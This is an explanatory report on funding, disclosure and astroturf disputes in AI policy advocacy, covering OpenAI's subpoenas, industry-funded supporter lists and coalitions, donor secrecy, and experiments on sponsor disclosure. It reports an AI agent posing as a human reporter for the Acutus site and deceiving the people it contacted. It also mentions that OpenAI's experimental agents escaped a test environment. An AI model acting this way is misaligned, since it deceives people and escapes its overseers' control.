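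The subpoenas produced little evidence but burdened the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterward, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

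### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

OpenAI had asked whether a rival was paying particular groups, but Sacks argued that donors had manufactured public opinion. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a post on X in which he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from billionaires in effective altruism. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. By her count, a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing that risk. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and said that Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder.

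Sacks was a venture capitalist who wanted light regulation, and he later started an AI super PAC of his own. As evidence that the money had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap doesn't show what the donors achieved, because the two countries also differ in their economies and in what newspapers may print. Sacks would have needed to show that Americans became more distrustful where or when the donors spent more.

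The donors had also mostly paid for warnings about extinction, which is not the public's main worry about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and sympathizes with it, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and that these worries "are not the ones the billionaires talk about." Seismic's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI supports him. The warnings might still have made some people more suspicious of AI companies in general, but the campaign was not very effective propaganda, since it was expensive and the public still ranked its subject last.

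### What the totals count

Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure includes funding for university laboratories, research institutes and blogs as well as campaigners. Open Philanthropy has even funded safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, donors spent the past decade mainly trying to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and turned to the general public only recently.

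Very little of the money went to protest. PauseAI's leaders say it operated on less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026. Adding the two grants to PauseAI US that appear in public records, totaling $300,000, brings the sum to less than 0.1 percent of $1 billion. Some protest groups keep their budgets secret, but even ten times that sum would be less than 1 percent.

The Bull Moose Project's figure of $5.9 billion is even less informative about protest, because it is a total for effective altruism, not just for AI advocacy. Effective altruists also pay for malaria nets and campaigns against factory farming.

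The American Energy Institute, which wants the country to build more energy infrastructure, gives a smaller figure of $39 million. The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure* describes this as foreign funding for supposedly grassroots opposition to data centers. The donors include the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, and the main recipients are Indivisible, a progressive political network, and four environmental organizations: 350.org, Oil Change International, GAIA and the Sierra Club.

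The article gives no years for the $39 million and itemizes only part of it. It lists $6.4 million for GAIA, $2.1 million for the Sierra Club and $7.5 million for 350.org and Indivisible, which makes $16 million, or $23.5 million if the last two received $7.5 million each. It also doesn't separate money for data center campaigns from money for these organizations' other work. 350.org, for example, has long campaigned against fossil fuels, and a gift to it counts toward the total even if the group spent the money on stopping a pipeline.

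Some of the money may have reached local opponents. The article says the national organizations pass funds to local groups and gives an example in Indianapolis, but it doesn't give an amount. It also says Sierra Club chapters coach residents to fight zoning changes, help that Tea Party groups seldom got from their national sponsors. Residents who accept coaching can still have their own reasons for opposing a data center. None of the recipients the article names is an AI safety group.

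### Paid video creators

AI safety groups have recently spent much more on online video than on protest. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on its program for creators. A year of that would be twice what PauseAI operated on over about three years. ControlAI has sponsored YouTube videos, including an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that got 1.8 million views. The videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

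The episode was ordinary advertising if viewers knew that ControlAI had paid for it; otherwise, ControlAI was hiding its role as a sponsor. The Inquirer does not say how the videos were labeled. ControlAI and Green both discussed the arrangement with its reporter, so they did not keep it secret from the press, but few viewers of a science video will read a newspaper article about its funding.

Disclosure is harder when a sponsor supports a creator rather than a single video. One eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. Viewers would not learn from a label on one video why a creator who used to review romance novels had started talking about AI.

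### Coxon's resignation and the charge of a coordinated operation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X that got more than 173 million views in under three weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon called for slower development of frontier AI, and the leaders of rival companies supported him. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with a similar aim, in July. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX."

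*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online two weeks after Coxon resigned, describes AI safety as a self-reinforcing system. It says that AI companies commission safety tests, safety organizations publicize alarming results, foundations subsidize the journalists who report them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more testers. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, fears that the same experts will decide what chatbots may say. Some of these incentives are real. Transformer, for example, covers AI safety with money from the field's largest donor. But people can respond to the same incentives without coordinating, and some of the report's evidence, such as the political views of one evaluator's chief executive, has little to do with whether the tests are sound.

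On October 29 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang starts with an incident that OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed on July 21, in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment. Two days later, two members of Congress who had received donations from Anthropic introduced bills on AI. The employees' letter appeared on July 28, with organizational support from the nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards.

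Wang traces both nonprofits to effective altruism through their funders and their leaders' careers. Some of these connections are substantial. Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. He also appears to be the Michael Page who had criticized OpenAI's subpoenas a year earlier, so the circle of people involved is small. Other connections are weak. For example, Wang counts the time Guidelight's Steven Adler spent at the Roots of Progress Institute against him, though the institute's purpose is to promote technological progress.

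These facts show that people with shared beliefs and some shared funders acted quickly when an incident gave them an opening, but not that they planned it in advance. Effective altruists did not arrange for OpenAI's agents to escape, and one of the two bills revised an earlier one, which explains its speed more simply than a secret plan would. The letter also named the two nonprofits that had helped with it. To prove a coordinated operation, Wang would need something like a plan from before July 21 or a payment for a public statement.

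A report that a public relations firm had helped Coxon added to the suspicion. Hiring a publicist doesn't make a belief insincere, and Coxon has just given up a job at Anthropic for his. It would matter more who paid the firm. If Coxon did, he bought publicity for his own opinion, but if an advocacy group paid and both kept quiet about it, he had a hidden sponsor, even if his views were sincere.

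### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) argued that people connected to the AI industry were running a messaging campaign of their own against AI safety advocates. He still runs The Midas Project, and some of the people and groups he criticizes are allies or backers of the industry he campaigns against.

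Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included claims that effective altruism was a "doomer cult," that AI safety was tied to the "woke left," and that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, as well as criticism of METR, an organization that tests AI models. All nine became more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the posts came from accounts linked to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

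Keyword searches can show when a phrase became popular and which accounts in the sample used it most. They are a poor way to find out who was responsible for a whole debate, because Johnston chose accounts that had taken part in the backlash. Suppose 5,000 people attacked effective altruism that month and 50 of them worked for industry groups. A sample of the 60 most prominent attackers might include all 50 and look like an industry campaign, even though those 50 were only 1 percent of the critics. They could still have had a large effect if they had most of the followers, so Johnston's evidence is better for identifying who amplified the attacks than who started them.

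The timing does not establish coordination either. Millions of people saw Coxon's thread, and anyone who disagreed with it had a reason to post that week. A search for posts praising Coxon would probably have found a spike on the same days, with many posts from people who work for AI safety groups. Better evidence would be the same unusual wording from several accounts within minutes, talking points that circulated privately beforehand, or payments to people who didn't disclose them. Researchers could also check whether accounts with industry ties reacted faster than similar accounts without them.

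Johnston and Wang therefore have the same problem. Each documents a network of people with common interests and a burst of activity after a news event, then treats the combination as a sign of central direction. Johnston is more careful, because he reports the participants who don't fit his theory and grants that well-funded AI safety groups deserve skepticism too.

### How the accused groups responded

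The groups faced accusations even when they disclosed their funding. The Midas Project's public tax return already showed its small income when OpenAI subpoenaed the group, and Wang took much of his evidence against Encode from its published list of supporters. Aileen Getty also faced accusations after she acknowledged funding climate protest. But disclosure changed what critics could plausibly say. Kwon could suggest in 2025 that Encode was hiding a sponsor, while Wang, working from Encode's list, could only object to who the sponsors were.

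Denials were most useful when they were specific. Calvin said that Musk had given Encode nothing and had never spoken to it. One bank record or email could have disproved this, but nobody produced one. Kremer's statement that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz was also specific, but it left out the loan from CAIS, which critics could still find. The San Francisco Foundation's private assurance to OpenAI did not prevent the subpoena.

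Calvin and Johnston also accused OpenAI of intimidation, and this brought them the most attention. Reporters covered the accusation, and current and former OpenAI employees criticized the company. Bell, at the San Francisco Foundation, worried that the attention was a distraction from the real issue, the restructuring. "[You] end up with a story about the subpoenas," she told Field. The publicity may have made other companies more reluctant to subpoena their critics, but the groups did not win their fight over the restructuring, which OpenAI completed that same month.

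Silence had mixed results. Calvin said nothing about the SB 53 request while the bill was pending because he didn't want to distract from it. The governor signed the bill, and Calvin could tell the whole story afterward. Coefficient Giving declined to comment when the Inquirer asked about its ties to the movement, and Tallinn did not respond. A funder may reasonably think that any answer will only produce another headline, but if it stays silent, its grantees have to explain its motives. In 2025, Coefficient Giving had told *Fortune* that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits, which did not answer the claim that its grants had paid for propaganda.

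Rebranding made little difference to the accusers. Wang's article, written about a year after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, identified the funder as Moskovitz's organization. Humans First changed its politics as well as how it described itself, but conservatives kept calling the group, whose chair by then sat on the Republican National Committee, a front for the left.

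## Supporter lists and coalitions paid for by AI companies

While critics were accusing AI safety groups of manufacturing public concern, pro-industry groups were paying to recruit supporters. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, used online ads to sign up at least half a million people it called grassroots advocates. OpenAI set up a child safety coalition without disclosing its role to some of the groups that endorsed it. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, has also kept sponsors secret, putting millions of dollars from unnamed donors into elections.

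### How Build American AI gathered its list

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors, but election filings show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. Build American AI bought ads through Google and Meta that asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." The group counted viewers who entered their contact details on a web page as supporters. Signing up did not commit them to attend a meeting, pay dues or call a politician, although the group's website offered a letter they could send to their legislators.

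Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to estimate that the ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026. For 500,000 names, that is $1 to $1.20 each. The ads had 10 to 12 million views, so if every name came from them, one view in 20 to 24 produced a sign-up. That is a high rate for advertising, and some of the names may have come from elsewhere. Leading the Future's leaders later put the list at close to a million, but we can't say what the later names cost without knowing what the group spent after March.

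The ads cost about as much as PauseAI spent on its entire operation from 2023 to mid-2026. If signing up takes one minute and attending a march takes four hours, including travel, the 500,000 names represent as much time as a march of about 2,100 people, seven times the turnout that PauseAI UK reported in February 2026. But politicians want to know how strongly people feel, and giving up an afternoon shows stronger feeling than giving up a minute. Even PauseAI's supporters who send emails through Activoice have at least contacted a politician.

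It is also unclear what the people on the list support. One ad included the line "Congress must act now," and another was an appeal to support President Trump's call for a national standard, so a person who wanted strict rules for AI companies could have signed up. Build American AI and its affiliates had not said what the standard should contain, and they had supported efforts to overturn state AI laws without a national standard. The letter on the group's website includes a request that legislators "clear away unnecessary regulations." Build American AI and Leading the Future did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

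Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware." He is a direct opponent of the group, and he may be underestimating the list. If one in a hundred people on it called Congress when asked, Congress would get 5,000 calls, and legislators might not know how the group had found the callers.

### The Stand With Crypto model

The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how useful such a list could be. Coinbase, a large American exchange, created a 501(c)(4) called Stand With Crypto and was one of the biggest donors to Fairshake, a super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates made crypto the biggest industry spender in the 2024 general election. Stand With Crypto and Fairshake had no formal connection but often worked toward the same ends. Fairshake spent money on races, while Stand With Crypto graded candidates on their crypto policies, set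 up local chapters, and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times.

Few of those supporters became effective organizers, according to Transformer, but they changed how the industry's demands looked. Politicians who dismissed them risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents. Reporters who doubted that many people voted based on crypto policy had to mention Stand With Crypto's numbers as evidence to the contrary.

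Chris Lehane, a strategist often credited with this approach, is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Josh Vlasto, who was Fairshake's main spokesman, co-leads Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also concludes that AI donors are closely following the crypto industry's model. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterms.

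Build American AI also paid influencers to spread its messages. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz had received one of the offers herself. According to Obsolete, a newsletter highly critical of OpenAI, a staff member at the agency running the campaign said the goal was to shift public debate subtly. The test for such videos, as for those that AI safety groups sponsor, is whether viewers could tell who had paid.

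### OpenAI's child safety coalition

In late 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, proposed a California ballot measure on children's use of AI, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had agreed on a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it. After objections from other child safety groups, the sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature.

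The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition launched publicly on March 17, with 14 organizations appearing as members. It asked child safety groups to endorse a list of general principles. On April 1 the *San Francisco Standard* reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that several of the groups had not known about its role. At least two groups withdrew. One nonprofit leader told the *Standard* that learning about OpenAI's involvement was "a very grimy feeling" and that the coalition's emails were "pretty misleading."

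Zukas (2026) summarizes the *Standard*'s report in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, a post on a software company's blog. In February, the emails described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense," and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. By March, the small print was gone. The coalition's homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI. Some emails named members of the state assembly as collaborators, but their offices told the *Standard* that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

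The sponsor was nevertheless on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form it filed with California in January, gives a committee name that begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI." Ann O'Leary signed the form. She had earlier complained that the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed kept dodging questions about their funders. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out about OpenAI's involvement and declined to join, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. The word "secretly" in that title is too strong, since the filing disclosed the sponsor, but a small nonprofit answering an email about child safety had little reason to search campaign filings.

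OpenAI and the coalition replied, "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation," as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. The reply defends the coalition's goal but doesn't explain why the emails left out OpenAI. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and received no answer before publishing *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The article pointed to a possible motive, since the proposed law would require age checks and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is involved in a company that sells them. Nobody has shown that this was why OpenAI supported the law. In August OpenAI (2026) wrote to the governor under its own name in support of SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots.

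### Acutus, the news site without reporters

In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen said he wrote for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had started the previous December, and offered only a written interview. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that Chen had contacted the group in February about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism."

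In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was an AI agent. Code that the website sent to every visitor's browser referred to an "AI interviewer" and included a button for generating a story draft. Publicly accessible internal records suggested that a human spent very little time on each article. The median time between resolving the first and last problem that the AI reviewer had flagged was 44 seconds. The site published 42 of its 94 articles despite the reviewer's overall verdict that they needed revision. AI detection software classified only three articles as human work, but the code is stronger evidence because such software can make mistakes.

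Johnston runs The Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed, and he says the same political network had targeted him personally. Anyone could check his evidence about how the site worked, but his evidence about who paid for it is less direct, and each step connecting the site to its funders needs to be assessed separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, ran Acutus | Its president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the four X posts linking to the site. One article quoted him, and some favored the firm's clients | Inferred |
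| Novus worked for Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus listed it as a client | Documented |
| Targeted Victory has ties to Leading the Future | Its chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
| A contractor for Leading the Future used Acutus | Leading the Future said this appeared to be the case | Largely conceded |
| Leading the Future knew about it | Some articles matched its arguments | Inferred, and denied |
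| OpenAI paid for it | Its president, Greg Brockman, donated to Leading the Future | Inferred, and denied |

Leading the Future said it had not heard of Acutus before the article, a vendor seemed to have used the site "without our knowledge," and it had ended the vendor's contract. This statement supports Johnston's case more than anything on Novus's client list, because in it the super PAC concedes a business link that he could only infer. But it doesn't establish that anyone at the super PAC ordered the articles. Futurism called the evidence of a link to OpenAI "not a smoking gun." Only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI. Others favored drug companies, property groups and Republican Senate candidates, which suggests a service with several customers.

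Acutus had few readers, but it could still do damage. When it wrote about John Sherman, the AI safety advocate, it asked clients of his video business whether they would keep working with him. Its operators also used the site's files to invite AI companies' software to read it, so its articles might have influenced chatbots' answers. It had published nothing new by August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

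### The anonymous accounts and OpenAI's denials

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, "John Doomer" replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. Obsolete reports the connection but doesn't explain how Lorenz and Johnston established it, so it is unclear whether the group ran the accounts, paid someone who did, or had a looser tie to them.

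If Build American AI did control "John Doomer," it was imitating a radical flank to discredit moderates. Leicht had warned that real extremists would damage AI safety groups, and a fake one could do the same harm even if the groups had recruited nobody. The account would also have produced the kind of violent language that people linked to the super PAC were blaming on AI safety advocates.

OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and has given them no funding or other support. It says Brockman's $25 million donation to Leading the Future was personal. Lehane helped set up the super PAC but told *WIRED* that he was not involved in its daily work. In June, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, and OpenAI again denied being one. Leamer may have been revealing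 a payment or speaking loosely about Brockman.

A company can benefit from a super PAC without funding it. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely describe the goals of the super PAC Leading the Future as OpenAI's goals, because OpenAI's executives fund it. OpenAI can then disown the super PAC's tactics while legislators still treat the group's threats as coming from OpenAI.

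### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Public First Action, founded to counter Leading the Future, is a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. It presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech," but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave it $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic barred the group from using that money to influence federal elections. When filings showed that Public First Action had sent $5.5 million to its super PACs, Transformer concluded in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that all of it must have come from other donors, whom the group declined to name. Transformer is itself funded by AI safety donors, so it had no obvious interest in making this criticism.

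The sums have since grown. The table combines figures up to September 30, 2026, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Super PAC | From Public First Action | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy (supports Democrats) | $15.40 million | $20.74 million |
| Defending Our Values (supports Republicans) | $7.94 million | $8.41 million |
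| Public First (bipartisan) | $1.00 million | $4.91 million |

Public First passed $4.35 million to the other two super PACs. Counting that money once, the three raised about $29.7 million, of which $24.3 million (82 percent) came through Public First Action. These figures exclude its network's gifts to other super PACs, such as one supporting the congressional candidate Scott Wiener, which received another $3 million in October.

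Some of the $24.3 million may have come from Anthropic rather than from unnamed donors. Anthropic gave Public First Action a second $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). If that gift could be spent on elections, it could have paid for most of the later transfers. The amount from unnamed donors is therefore between the original $5.5 million and $24.3 million. Even a restricted gift can free other donations for campaigns, just as the Climate Emergency Fund's training grants can free other donations for protests.

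Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of Public First Action's money by the end of June. The group said then that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not added to its first $20 million. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. Anthropic may be the largest single donor, but about $60 million came from others, and outsiders can't tell how much of that came from Anthropic's employees or investors.

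Donors who gave directly to the bipartisan super PAC had to disclose their names. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic employees supplied about four-fifths of the $3.9 million the super PAC received from individuals, based on the list in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000, told Transformer that sending donations through a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard." The practice is fairly standard in Washington, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue.

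### Which of these campaigns are astroturf

Walker's definition requires a campaign both to hide its sponsor and to claim to come from the public. The four tests show more fully where each campaign falls short.

| Test | Build American AI's list | OpenAI's coalition | Acutus | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hide its sponsor? | Partly: Leading the Future's gifts are public, but other donors are not | Yes, in emails and on its website, though not in state filings | Yes | It discloses Anthropic but hides most other donors |
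| Do participants hold the view without pay? | Probably, but the ads left the view unclear | Yes | It seems to have had almost no human participants | Its named donors appear to, but it is not a membership group |
| Who sets the goals? | Its staff and funders | OpenAI | Whoever ran the site | Its leaders, with unknown influence from donors |
| Does it state its numbers truthfully? | The count may be accurate, but "grassroots" overstates what it means | It listed at least three groups that did not know about OpenAI | It advertised contributors who probably did not exist | It makes no comparable claim about supporters |

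OpenAI's coalition fits the definition best of the four. Its members were real organizations that cared about children, but its emails and website presented a company's campaign as their own. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the website for the *Standard* and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing." The state filing is a partial defense, because anyone who looked could have found the sponsor. Humans First also left its sponsor off its website, but its organizers named CAIS when a reporter asked. None of the groups at its protests has said it was misled about who was behind an endorsement.

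Build American AI meets the second part of the definition more clearly than the first. It describes people it recruited through advertising as a grassroots movement, but its link to Leading the Future is public. It could fix most of the problem by disclosing how it found its supporters and how many have done more than sign up.

Acutus hid its sponsor and lied about its independence, but it posed as a news organization rather than a group of citizens, so it is better described as fake journalism than as astroturf. The two X accounts posed as ordinary people with opinions about AI, so they would be astroturf in the strict sense if Build American AI controlled them.

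Public First Action is not astroturf, because it doesn't present itself as a spontaneous movement. Its secrecy about donors may still matter more than the secrecy of Build American AI's list, because Public First Action helps pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future has to name its donors, and this had consequences in 2026. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and that a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving to the super PAC. Employees and voters can't put that kind of pressure on Public First Action's donors without knowing who they are.

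## Experiments on what happens to trust when a sponsor is revealed

The child safety groups that left OpenAI's coalition had a personal reason to be angry, but most people who hear about a hidden sponsor are not personally involved. Experiments are the best way to find out how they react, because researchers can tell some participants about the sponsor and not others. Most of these experiments study hidden sponsors who are later exposed. Fewer study donors that a group names from the start, and very few study false accusations.

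### Front groups before and after exposure

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) followed 204 American students over four weeks. The study used three real groups with misleading names. The National Wetlands Coalition, for example, had Exxon-Mobil among its sponsors and opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. The students gave their opinions in the first week. In the third week they read a press release based on one group's website, and in the fourth they read a news story that exposed the group and named one of its corporate sponsors.

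| Average rating (1 to 7) | At the start | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Support for government action on the issue | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |

The disguise worked until the news story exposed it. Afterward, the students trusted both the group and the company less than they had at the start, and their support for government action was almost back to its original level. But every student read the news story, so there was no comparison group, and some of that support might have returned in a week anyway as the students forgot the press release.

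In the second week, 116 of the students had also read a general warning about front groups, which the researchers attributed to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, a group they had made up. The warning helped a little. After the press release, these students' support for government action averaged 5.45, compared with 5.13 for the others. The warning did not change what they thought of the front group.

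Charles Cho and colleagues also tested whether the disguise works, according to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing*. They created mock websites about global warming, some astroturf and some grassroots, and had more than 200 undergraduates use them. Students who used the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of warming than students who used the grassroots sites. The two kinds of site argued for different conclusions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the disguise itself.

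Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, compared two ways for the same lobby to campaign. They started from a real Swiss case in which a student job agency advertised for people to pose online as critical citizens and argue against limits on executive pay. A public relations firm working for the main business lobby had hired the agency, although the lobby denied any involvement. German business students read either a version of this story or one in which a pro-business student association joined forces with the lobby. Trust averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale for the first story and 3.58 for the second. Perceived authenticity differed less, at 3.30 and 3.74, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

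The experiment had only 82 valid answers, although the paper's introduction mentions 138 students. Lock and Seele noticed that even the second version scored below the middle of the scale, and they suspect that astroturfing has made people distrust real grassroots campaigns too. Their data can't show this, because both versions featured a business lobby defending executive bonuses, which many people would distrust however it campaigned.

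### Trust in other groups

Walker and Le (2022) tested the suspicion more directly in *Poisoning the Well*, using two survey experiments about a local advocacy organization that turned out to be a front, for a company in the first experiment and a think tank in the second. They told some participants that the sponsor was highly reputable, told others that it had a poor reputation, and told the rest nothing about its reputation. In both experiments, the revelation reduced trust in advocacy groups as a whole, including groups that had nothing to do with the front. The declines were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they could still be small.

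Walker and Le call the mechanism categorical stigmatization. People generally trust advocacy groups to speak for the constituents they claim to represent, but few check whether a particular group really does. They judge it partly by their opinion of such groups in general. When a reporter exposes a front group, that general opinion falls, and honest groups lose trust too.

Suppose a woman who lives near the chemical plant that Clear River wants to close believes that one local campaign in 20 is a front. She then reads that a company was secretly running a group across town, and raises her estimate to about one in five. Her confidence that Clear River is genuine falls from 95 to about 80 percent, even though Clear River has done nothing. If she had already thought that half of all campaigns were fake, the news would have changed her estimate much less. Lock and Seele's results are consistent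 with this account, because students who thought such lobbying was common trusted the organization less. But that was only a correlation, and it may be that suspicious people assume the worst about everything.

The think tank experiment is the closest to the case of Humans First and CAIS. It suggests that a sponsor can damage trust even if it has nothing to sell. But Walker and Le studied fronts that exist to serve their sponsors, while Humans First soon began acting independently.

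Their findings also support Anton Leicht's warning about recruited activists, though only partly, because he was mainly worried about how politicians would react.

If exposing one front group reduces trust in a whole category of groups, the sponsor bears only part of the damage. Fairplay declined to join OpenAI's coalition, but it could still lose the trust of parents who read about the coalition and became wary of child safety groups. A company that opposes regulation might benefit, since the groups that lose trust include its critics, although the students in Pfau's experiment also thought less of the sponsoring company. We don't know whether the damage is worse for groups that share the front's issue or its donors. That would matter a great deal for AI safety groups, because many of them depend on the same few funders.

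### Protesters with a secret foreign backer

*Muddying the Waters* (Chow and Levin, 2025) reports the largest experiments on protest, with 2,563 American and 2,664 Canadian adults. Participants read about a protest by 5,000 people against an oil pipeline near a community's water supply. About two-thirds also read that, according to intelligence agencies, Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway had given the protest leaders money or training to sabotage a rival's fossil fuel industry. The rest read that there had been no interference.

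The report of foreign backing lowered the share of people who wanted the government to make concessions by about 6 percentage points in both countries. It raised the share who wanted police to arrest the protesters by about 8 points in the United States and 11 in Canada. Chow and Levin had expected money to do more harm than training, because a funder can threaten to stop paying, but the two did about equal harm. The effects also did not clearly differ by which country had helped, whether the help came before or after the protests began, or whether the agencies were 75 or 100 percent sure.

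The report raised support for arrests by 12 points among Americans who cared strongly about the environment, compared with 4 points among those who cared little. Chow and Levin think the first group felt betrayed. Alternatively, people who cared little may have already favored arrests, leaving fewer of them to change their minds. Either way, the protesters lost support among the people most likely to join them.

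Participants did not change their views on fracking or pipelines. The students in Pfau's experiment also ended up close to their original views, so revealing a sponsor seems to reduce trust in the people making an argument more than belief in their argument. A scandal about who funds an AI safety group might therefore drive away supporters without making anyone less worried about AI.

These results may exaggerate the harm an American foundation would do. Doubts about the protesters' commitment accounted for only 15 to 18 percent of the lost support for concessions, and for less of the increased support for arrests. In the United States, worry about the country's energy supply explained a little more. Most of the effect had some other cause, perhaps hostility to foreign meddling, which a donor in California would not provoke.

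Chow told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that protesters "really should be careful about taking foreign money." That may be good advice, but he and Levin tested only secret help. They point out that the Soviet Union openly backed the American civil rights movement without making it less popular, and suggest this was because the backing came after the movement had begun. Timing made no difference in their own experiment, so the openness may have mattered more.

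### Donors named from the start

Almost all research on disclosed donors studies election advertising. An attack ad is a poor substitute for a protest group because it has no volunteers whose sincerity viewers can judge. The results apply more directly to super PACs and the groups that finance them, such as Public First Action.

*Attacks without Consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky 2015) reports three experiments in which participants saw the same attack ad with different sponsors. Candidates fared better when someone else, particularly an independent group, made the attack than when they made it themselves. The groups' names may be part of the reason. *Reading the Fine Print*, which deals with ads about ballot measures and other issues, gives the example of "Californians Against Higher Taxes," a name that suggests ordinary taxpayers regardless of who funds the group.

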